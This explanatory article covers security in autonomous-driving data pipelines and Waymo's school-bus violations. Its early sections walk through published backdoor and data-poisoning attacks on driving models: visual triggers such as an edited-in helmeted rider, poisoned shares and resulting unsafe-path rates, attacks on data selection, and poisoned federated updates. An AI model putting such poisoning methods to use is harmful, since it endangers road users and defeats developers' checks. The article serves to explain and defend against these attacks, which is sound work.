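Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary tests reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model drives normally until a particular cue appears, such as an object or a pattern, and then does what the attacker wants. Security researchers call this cue a "trigger", but it is unrelated to the triggers that select clips.

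Average accuracy can survive because of how the training error adds up:

L = (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_planted,

where p is the planted share. If p is 0.01, the clean clips dominate and the model has to keep driving well on them. But the cue appears only in the planted clips, so the network can learn a separate response to it without getting worse at anything else. Ordinary tests then find nothing, because their clips don't contain the cue. Even if one test clip in 100,000 did contain it, and the model failed every such clip, accuracy would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

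In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a system that predicts the next moments of video and plans a path from that prediction. They took clips from the public nuScenes dataset and edited a delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the four frames the model sees, leaving the four frames it has to predict unchanged. The model therefore learned that such a rider vanishes. The planner trained only on clean data, and the attackers changed no recorded path.

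In the test scenes, the safe response to the rider was to slow down or stop. In 12.5% of these scenes, a model trained without planted clips removed the rider from its prediction and planned to drive on. The share rose to 70.0% when 2.5% of the training clips were planted, and to 86.2% when 5% were. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned models had a lower path error than the clean one (33.8 with 5% planted clips, compared with 37.2), so a carmaker that looked only at those scores would have chosen a poisoned model.

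Lookalikes also set off the backdoor. A rider in blue clothes triggered it in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so testers who varied the riders' appearance might notice a problem without knowing the cue. The test was open-loop and covered one system, so it doesn't show how often a car would have hit the rider.

The attacker has to edit the clips, because real riders don't vanish between frames and so the attack can't be staged in the street. The carmaker can detect edits to its own fleet's clips by checking their signatures again just before training. But Shuai and colleagues point out that developers also adapt their models using outside driving logs and published models. Tesla, for example, has trained on internet videos of Chinese streets, which no car has signed.

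Researchers have planted backdoors in other kinds of model too. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), by Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Changan, used an image generator to add natural-looking objects, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud, to road pictures. These cues make the detector shift, rotate or lose the lane markings. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked an object detector using an everyday cue, a person holding an umbrella overhead. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested models that learn to act by imitating recordings. It added a small red patch to some of the frames whose recorded action was "gas" and left the action itself correct.

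| Experiment | Type of model | Poisoned share | Effect when the cue appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction and planning | 2.5% | Unsafe path in 70.0% of cases |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction and planning | 5% | Unsafe path in 86.2% of cases |
| *CIS-BA* | Object detector | 0.9% | Success rate levels off above this share |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* | Imitation of recorded actions | 2.31% | Attacker controls the action almost every time |

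Planting more poisoned clips makes an attack easier to notice. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tested attacks that poisoned 10% to 40% of a driving agent's training data and used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger. The attacks worked better when more of the data was poisoned, but the agent's normal driving got worse.

One per cent of the 28,130 training clips that Shuai and colleagues used is 281 clips, but in a fleet dataset of a million clips it is 10,000. If the server accepts at most one clip per car per day, an attacker with ten cars would need almost three years to send that many. But if a carmaker updates its model on 400 new tyre clips and 4,000 replayed ones, the attacker needs to plant only 44 clips to reach 1%. The experiments don't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of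 examples.

These are all laboratory results, and no poisoning of a production driving fleet is on public record. An attack could have gone unnoticed, since a successful backdoor would leave the usual test scores unchanged. But there may also have been few attacks, because criminals can make money more easily by stealing cars or data.

### Why selection can favour planted clips

An attacker can make a planted clip look like the rare or difficult clips that a data loop looks for. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a developer who could label only 10% of a pool of new images and chose those the model was least certain about. The attackers had planted a faint pattern in 0.5% of the pool but left the content recognisable, so the labellers labelled these images correctly.

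Random selection picked about 8% of the planted images. Selection by uncertainty picked about 29%, because the attackers had started with images that were already difficult for the model. After the attackers adjusted the images to make the model even less certain, selection by two common measures of uncertainty picked 89% and 96%. In a pool of 100,000 images, that would raise the planted share from 0.5% of the pool to at least 4.5% of the images that the developer labels and trains on. The backdoor then worked in 44% to 48% of cases, compared with 16% under random selection, and accuracy on clean images was unaffected. These figures come from tests on small pictures of everyday objects, not driving scenes.

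The idea is older than these experiments. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), attackers controlled which samples a system picked for labelling in 94.8% of cases, even though clean samples outnumbered theirs by 50 to 1.

The attack tested by Zhi and colleagues required the model's weights. Images prepared for one model gave the attackers no advantage on another with a different design or different starting weights. But a carmaker can't rely on keeping its model secret, because each car contains the driving model and its triggers, and a skilled owner may be able to extract them. Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several selection rules or choosing between them at random. A carmaker loses little by dropping uncertainty as a selection rule, because it did worse than random choice in the MOSAIC experiment.

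Discarding outliers, the clips least like the others, is a risky defence because the triggers exist to find unusual clips. The example fleet uploads 40,400 clips a day, of which 400 show a tyre. A filter that discards the oddest 1% removes 404 clips, which in the worst case include all 400 tyre clips.

Having a person review the flagged clips is safer. Suppose 20 clips in a day's uploads are planted, and the filter flags 90% of them along with 1% of the honest ones. The reviewer then has to watch about 422 clips, or 70 minutes of video, to find 18 planted ones. A person can recognise a crude fake, but not a faint pattern in a correctly labelled picture. Signatures help with faint patterns because they let engineers see whether a few cars sent most of the suspicious clips.

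### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the clips stay in the cars, so the server cannot inspect them, and one hostile car can have a large effect. If nine honest cars raise a model weight by 0.01 and a hostile one lowers it by 1.00, the average change is −0.091, so the weight moves the wrong way. If the server uses the median instead, the change is +0.01 and the attack fails. But the median also ignores an honest car that has seen something new. If only one car in ten has come across a tyre in the road and raises a weight by 0.05, while the others leave it alone, the median change is zero.

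Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested such attacks on ten simulated agents that learned to keep a safe distance on a motorway near Baltimore. Without an attack, the shared model avoided a collision in every test scenario. With two hostile agents and plain averaging, it avoided a collision in only 8% to 15% of scenarios, depending on which of eight attacks they used. Using the median instead protected the model against four of the attacks, but under the other four the rate fell to between 7% and 14%.

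The paper's own method compares each update with earlier combined updates, then keeps only those close to a central one. It avoided every collision even with four hostile agents out of ten, but failed once more than half were hostile. It also depends on a well-chosen setting. The strictest setting tested rejected so many honest updates that the method avoided only 11% to 23% of collisions under every attack.

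An attack that makes a model crash in nine scenarios out of ten mostly wastes time against a carmaker that tests its models, because the model would fail its first test in the simulator. A model altered by a targeted attack is more likely to pass. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), some of the vehicles relabelled malicious data as harmless. The shared detector then missed attacks but still classified harmless traffic correctly.

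In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) achieved a similar effect without changing any labels. They attacked a detector of anomalies in the short messages vehicles broadcast to one another by altering harmless examples to resemble malicious ones. The attack grew stronger as they compromised more vehicles. A defence that finds and relabels suspicious examples kept the attack's success low without reducing normal accuracy. Both experiments concern security monitoring, so they are only indirect evidence about driving models.

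A defence that works in one experiment can fail in another. In *XFED* (2026), a study of federated learning in general, a measure of the damage under one defence rose from 22 to 73 as the share of hostile participants grew from 5% to 20%. Only FLTrust, which compares every update with one the server computes from its own small trusted dataset, resisted the attack throughout. But in Zhang's driving experiment, FLTrust did badly against at least four of the eight attacks.

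*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that methods that exclude outliers depend on an honest majority. An attacker breaking into cars one at a time would be unlikely to gain control of 400,000 in a fleet of a million. But many cars run the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes flaws, since repaired, that gave outsiders access to the door locks and engine start of every connected car from two carmakers. Those flaws did not involve training, but an attacker with similar access to the computer that trains the model in each car could control the majority.

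### The upload channel and the stored recordings

The car and the server encrypt their connection and check each other's identity. Someone who intercepts an upload can then see only when the car sends data and how much. An attacker could still block uploads, for example from one district, and the next model would learn less about that district's streets. Engineers can notice this by monitoring how many clips arrive from each area.

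The server's store is a much better target for thieves, because it holds data from the whole fleet. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, left several terabytes of data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Seats, Audis and Škodas easily accessible to outsiders. For 460,000 of the cars, the location data was precise enough to reveal the drivers' habits, and for Volkswagen and Seat models it was accurate to ten centimetres. Some of the data could be linked to owners' names, addresses and phone numbers.

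Outsiders could get a copy of an application's memory, which contained the login details for Cariad's cloud storage. A whistleblower told the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, which notified Cariad on 26 November 2024, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*. Cariad reacted within hours and said it had no sign that anyone else had used the access. The exposure affected only cars whose owners had registered for online services.

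Encrypted storage does little to stop someone with valid login details, because the system usually decrypts the data for them. Login details that expire within an hour would have limited the damage at Cariad, as would keeping names and locations in separate systems. Cariad said it had collected the data to improve its batteries and their software, which hardly requires locations accurate to ten centimetres. A data loop has a better reason to keep exact positions, because engineers compare clips with maps, so its data needs stricter protection than Cariad's had.

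Carmakers also share customers' data deliberately, and it can then leak from any recipient. In *Automakers routinely share personally identifiable connected-car data with third parties, report says*, Smalley (2026) reports that 19 of the 21 carmakers in the Northeastern University study of connected cars shared customers' data widely. Seven of the 30 companion apps sent details such as names, email addresses or precise locations to at least one outside company.

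### Labellers and other staff

Labellers have to look at the recordings, so encryption can't keep the pictures from them. Tesla's labellers, for example, identify objects in recordings from customers' cars to train its driving system (Asia Financial, *Tesla Workers Shared Images Recorded by Customers’ Cars*). In April 2023, Reuters reported, based on interviews with nine former employees, that groups of Tesla employees had privately shared sensitive recordings from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. One former employee said staff could see into people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car (Fortune, 2023).

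Reuters could not obtain any of the recordings, and some former employees said they had seen colleagues share pictures only for legitimate work, according to PetaPixel's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Images Captured by Customers’ Cars* (2023). Tesla did not reply to Reuters. US senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the company why its policies and technical measures had not prevented the sharing. A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action, according to Mollman's *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (2023).

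A carmaker can limit what labellers see by removing location data, blurring faces and showing only the frames that need labels. Labelling software can prevent downloads and log who opened each clip, though it can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

Labellers could also sabotage the model by leaving objects unlabelled. To detect this, the carmaker can have two people label the same clip independently, or mix in clips for which it already has reliable labels. Neither check would reveal Zhi's planted images, because their labels are correct.

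### The training system and the update channel

An intruder in the training system can change the finished weights directly, without poisoning any clips. One defence is to keep a signed list of approved clips and their checksums, and to check the data against it just before training. Another is to require two people to approve any change to the list, the training code or the finished model. The carmaker should also record the checksum of the model that passed the tests, so that nobody can swap the model unnoticed before release.

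The update channel needs the strictest protection, because one false package could reach every car. Cars check the carmaker's signature before they install anything, but with a single signing key, a thief who steals it can sign malicious software for the whole fleet. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates that researchers presented in 2016, divides this power between two servers:

- The image repository lists every package that the carmaker has approved. The carmaker signs the list with keys that it keeps offline.
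- The director decides which packages each car should install. Its key has to be online, because it answers cars all day.

A car with full checking installs a package only if both servers' signed lists agree on it. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore send only packages that the carmaker has already approved. The car also checks that a package suits its hardware and isn't older than the installed version. Regular time stamps, signed with another key, prevent an attacker from hiding a security update by showing the car an old list forever. Because of the version check, the carmaker has to reissue an earlier model under a new version number to send it to its cars again.

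Uptane ensures that the carmaker released the package, but it doesn't check whether the model inside is sound. If an attacker has planted a backdoor through the training data, the carmaker signs the compromised model and sends it to the fleet.

### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has been in force since January 2021. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first audits and certifies the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, as Regulation 156 requires for software updates. The authority then checks, for each vehicle type, that the carmaker has assessed the risks, taken suitable measures and tested them.

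The regulation also covers cars in use. The carmaker has to monitor for attacks, respond to them within a reasonable time and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists countermeasures and threats, including attacks through the carmaker's servers, staff who misuse their access and stolen signing keys for updates. Poisoned training data isn't listed by name, but the carmaker has to consider risks beyond the list.

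Carmakers usually show that they comply by following ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021. Its central part is the threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. Engineers list what an attacker could harm and how, and rate the consequences for safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. They then estimate how feasible each attack is, combine the two ratings into a risk value, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

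Aledhari and colleagues describe one way to rate feasibility, the exploitability score from a common system for grading software flaws:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

V is 0.85 for an attack over the internet and 0.20 for one that requires touching the device. C is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no existing access rights, and U is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything. Both are lower otherwise. A simple attack over the internet that meets both conditions scores 3.89, the maximum. A complex attack on a car's computer with the owner's tools scores 0.52, which counts as very low.

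That low score could mislead a carmaker. It reflects the effort of attacking one car, but an attacker who extracts the driving model from that car has the weights needed to tune planted clips for every car that runs it. The score also has no sensible value for an attack that uses an object left in the street, because the attacker exploits no software flaw.

Much of the data loop lies outside the standard, which covers the vehicle's electronics and their interfaces but not external systems such as training servers. Carmakers use general information-security standards for those systems, and the German industry's TISAX scheme audits suppliers, including firms that handle recordings. A labelling firm that protects the clips well can pass such an audit even if its labels are wrong.

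## Waymo's school bus failures, step by step

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. From the start of the 2025 school year, Waymo's driverless cars drove past buses that were showing these signals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found a cause, fixed it and recalled the software, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. Official documents cover most steps of the loop, but Waymo's training data and test results are not public.

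### The release that brought the fault

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the company's driverless cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move the car out of the way.

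The feature was unchanged but received different input. According to Waymo, the old software handled these encounters and the new software did not, which makes them negative flips. Waymo didn't disclose whether it had retrained a prediction network, rewritten code or both.

A regression test could easily have missed the fault, because the car stopped correctly at first and a test scene that ended there would count as a pass. Austin's school year began on 19 August, the day before the release date, so any road tests during the summer holidays may have missed it too, because few school buses would have been running.

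### Who noticed

On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA learned about this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

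Waymo's monitoring also found an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The date suggests that this was the Atlanta incident, though NHTSA says the car in Atlanta stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the fault.

All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo received its cars' citations by mail. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November.

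The cameras on the buses can catch illegal passes that the fleet's own triggers and log searches miss, because the cameras don't depend on what the car recognised.

The two sources of evidence also differ on the cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. So at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause, or one that Waymo had not connected with the fault, and the recall filing doesn't explain them.

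### The repair and the violations around it

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. In the new software, clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation. The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event, which is quick for a fleet of this size. Waymo did not need any authority's approval before making the change.

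On 20 November the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), in which its lawyers counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a Waymo car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

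The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the correction, so the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo's assurance was premature, because the installation had only begun on the day of its letter. News reports have muddled the order of these events. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, for example, gives 17 November as the date of the update and then mentions the five violations, which wrongly implies that they came after it.

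The district's letter, its later count and the recall filing give this sequence for Austin:

| Period | Software on the cars | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November | Faulty release, on most cars from mid-September | 14 |
| 5 to 14 November | Correction reaching the cars in stages | 5 |
| 17 November to 12 January | Correction on every affected car | 5 |

The first violation that clearly followed the completed update happened on 1 December. A district representative quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* said the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before the car passed.

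The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The restriction would have covered about eight hours of each school day, and Waymo evidently thought the remaining risk didn't justify it.

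On 24 November, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop service at those hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then every affected car had been running the correction for more than three weeks, so the recall documented the defect but required no further changes to the cars.

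### Collecting the missing data

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, which it described to The Independent as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026).

This is a different problem from the one in the recall filing, which attributes the failures to a prediction about what the bus would do. Recordings of lights instead help a perception model recognise that a bus is loading. Waymo apparently suspected a second weakness, which could account for some of the violations it hadn't linked to the first.

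Staged recordings suit this kind of gap because the staff know when the lights are on, so the labels are certain, and can record each make of bus from many angles. But recordings made with two cars and seven buses in a car park have little variety in weather, traffic or glare, and they don't show how to behave while a child is crossing.

Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said there were "another two or three violations" after the session. These violations are weak evidence about the value of the recordings, because Waymo was still reviewing them in mid-January and the new data may not have reached the cars by then.

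### 12 January: the wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own investigation on 23 January, as Education Week (2026) reported. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, describes the most informative case.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear, and the road was dry and had no central divider. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

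Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance. A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The fault described in the recall doesn't explain this event. The car stopped, and its software's uncertainty about the bus triggered a request for help. A human agent gave the wrong answer, and the system allowed the car to proceed based on it. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer or what they could see.

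Retraining the perception model would help only indirectly, by reducing how often the car requests help. If a car requests help at one stopped bus in 50, and agents answer one request in 100 wrongly, the car passes one bus in 5,000 because of a human error. A better perception model that halved the number of requests would at best halve that rate. The reduction might be smaller, because the remaining requests would involve the buses that are hardest for both people and software to see.

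A remote agent's wrong answer could also damage the next model. If a company saved agents' answers as labels, it would add a clip of a loading school bus marked as inactive, and a model trained on that clip would learn the agent's mistake. There is no evidence that Waymo did this, but any company that trains on agents' answers needs to check them as it checks other labels.

The more direct remedy is to limit the effect of an agent's answer. The software could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car waiting until the bus moves off. Both would cause delays, and a car waiting for a parked bus with faulty lights could block a street. Those drawbacks seem small compared with the risk to a child crossing the road.

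NHTSA had already asked about this part of the system in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The agency asked what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance in each incident. The deadline for responding was 20 January, eight days after the agent's error.

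### Better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its Safety Board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the recall filing includes no figures for people or for Waymo's cars. Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but crash counts leave out the bus violations in the recall, because none led to a collision.

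Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. On East Oltorf Street, the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of them. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than about one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and that share isn't public. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to settle the question.

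The Austin figures are only weak evidence of improvement after the update. The district put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. If about three of the eight weeks between 17 November and 12 January were school holidays, an unchanged rate would have produced seven or eight violations. There were five, and at the old rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. The later record, if complete, is much stronger evidence. In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That period includes roughly 20 weeks of school, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 citations in Austin alone.

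The improvement is therefore probably real, but its cause is unknown. Waymo credits "significant improvements to vehicle behavior" and doesn't say whether they came from new training data, different rules for remote agents or something else. Citations also cover only what a camera or a police officer recorded, so they provide little evidence about districts without cameras on their buses.

### What the federal agencies have found

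The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026) reports that the NTSB began investigating another case, from 25 March, in which children were boarding the bus. The board has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents, but it intends to issue safety recommendations.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had reported the repair complete. The agency will also examine what caused those later incidents. It hasn't concluded that the repair failed, but it could eventually demand a new or wider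 recall.

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update is hard to reconcile with the public record. The district counted 19 violations before the update was complete, and only seven later Austin cases are described here, five by 12 January, one on 14 January and one on 25 March. If NHTSA included all 19 earlier violations, it must know of at least 20 later incidents. It may have included fewer, because its summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which compared the agency's filing with press reports, found that NHTSA keeps confidential both the total number of incidents and the number Waymo reported.

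The missing incidents could have happened in other cities, or Waymo could have found them in its own driving logs and reported them to the agency. If they came from the logs, Waymo was detecting far more of its cars' failures than the bus cameras were, and the delay came from finding a fix that worked.
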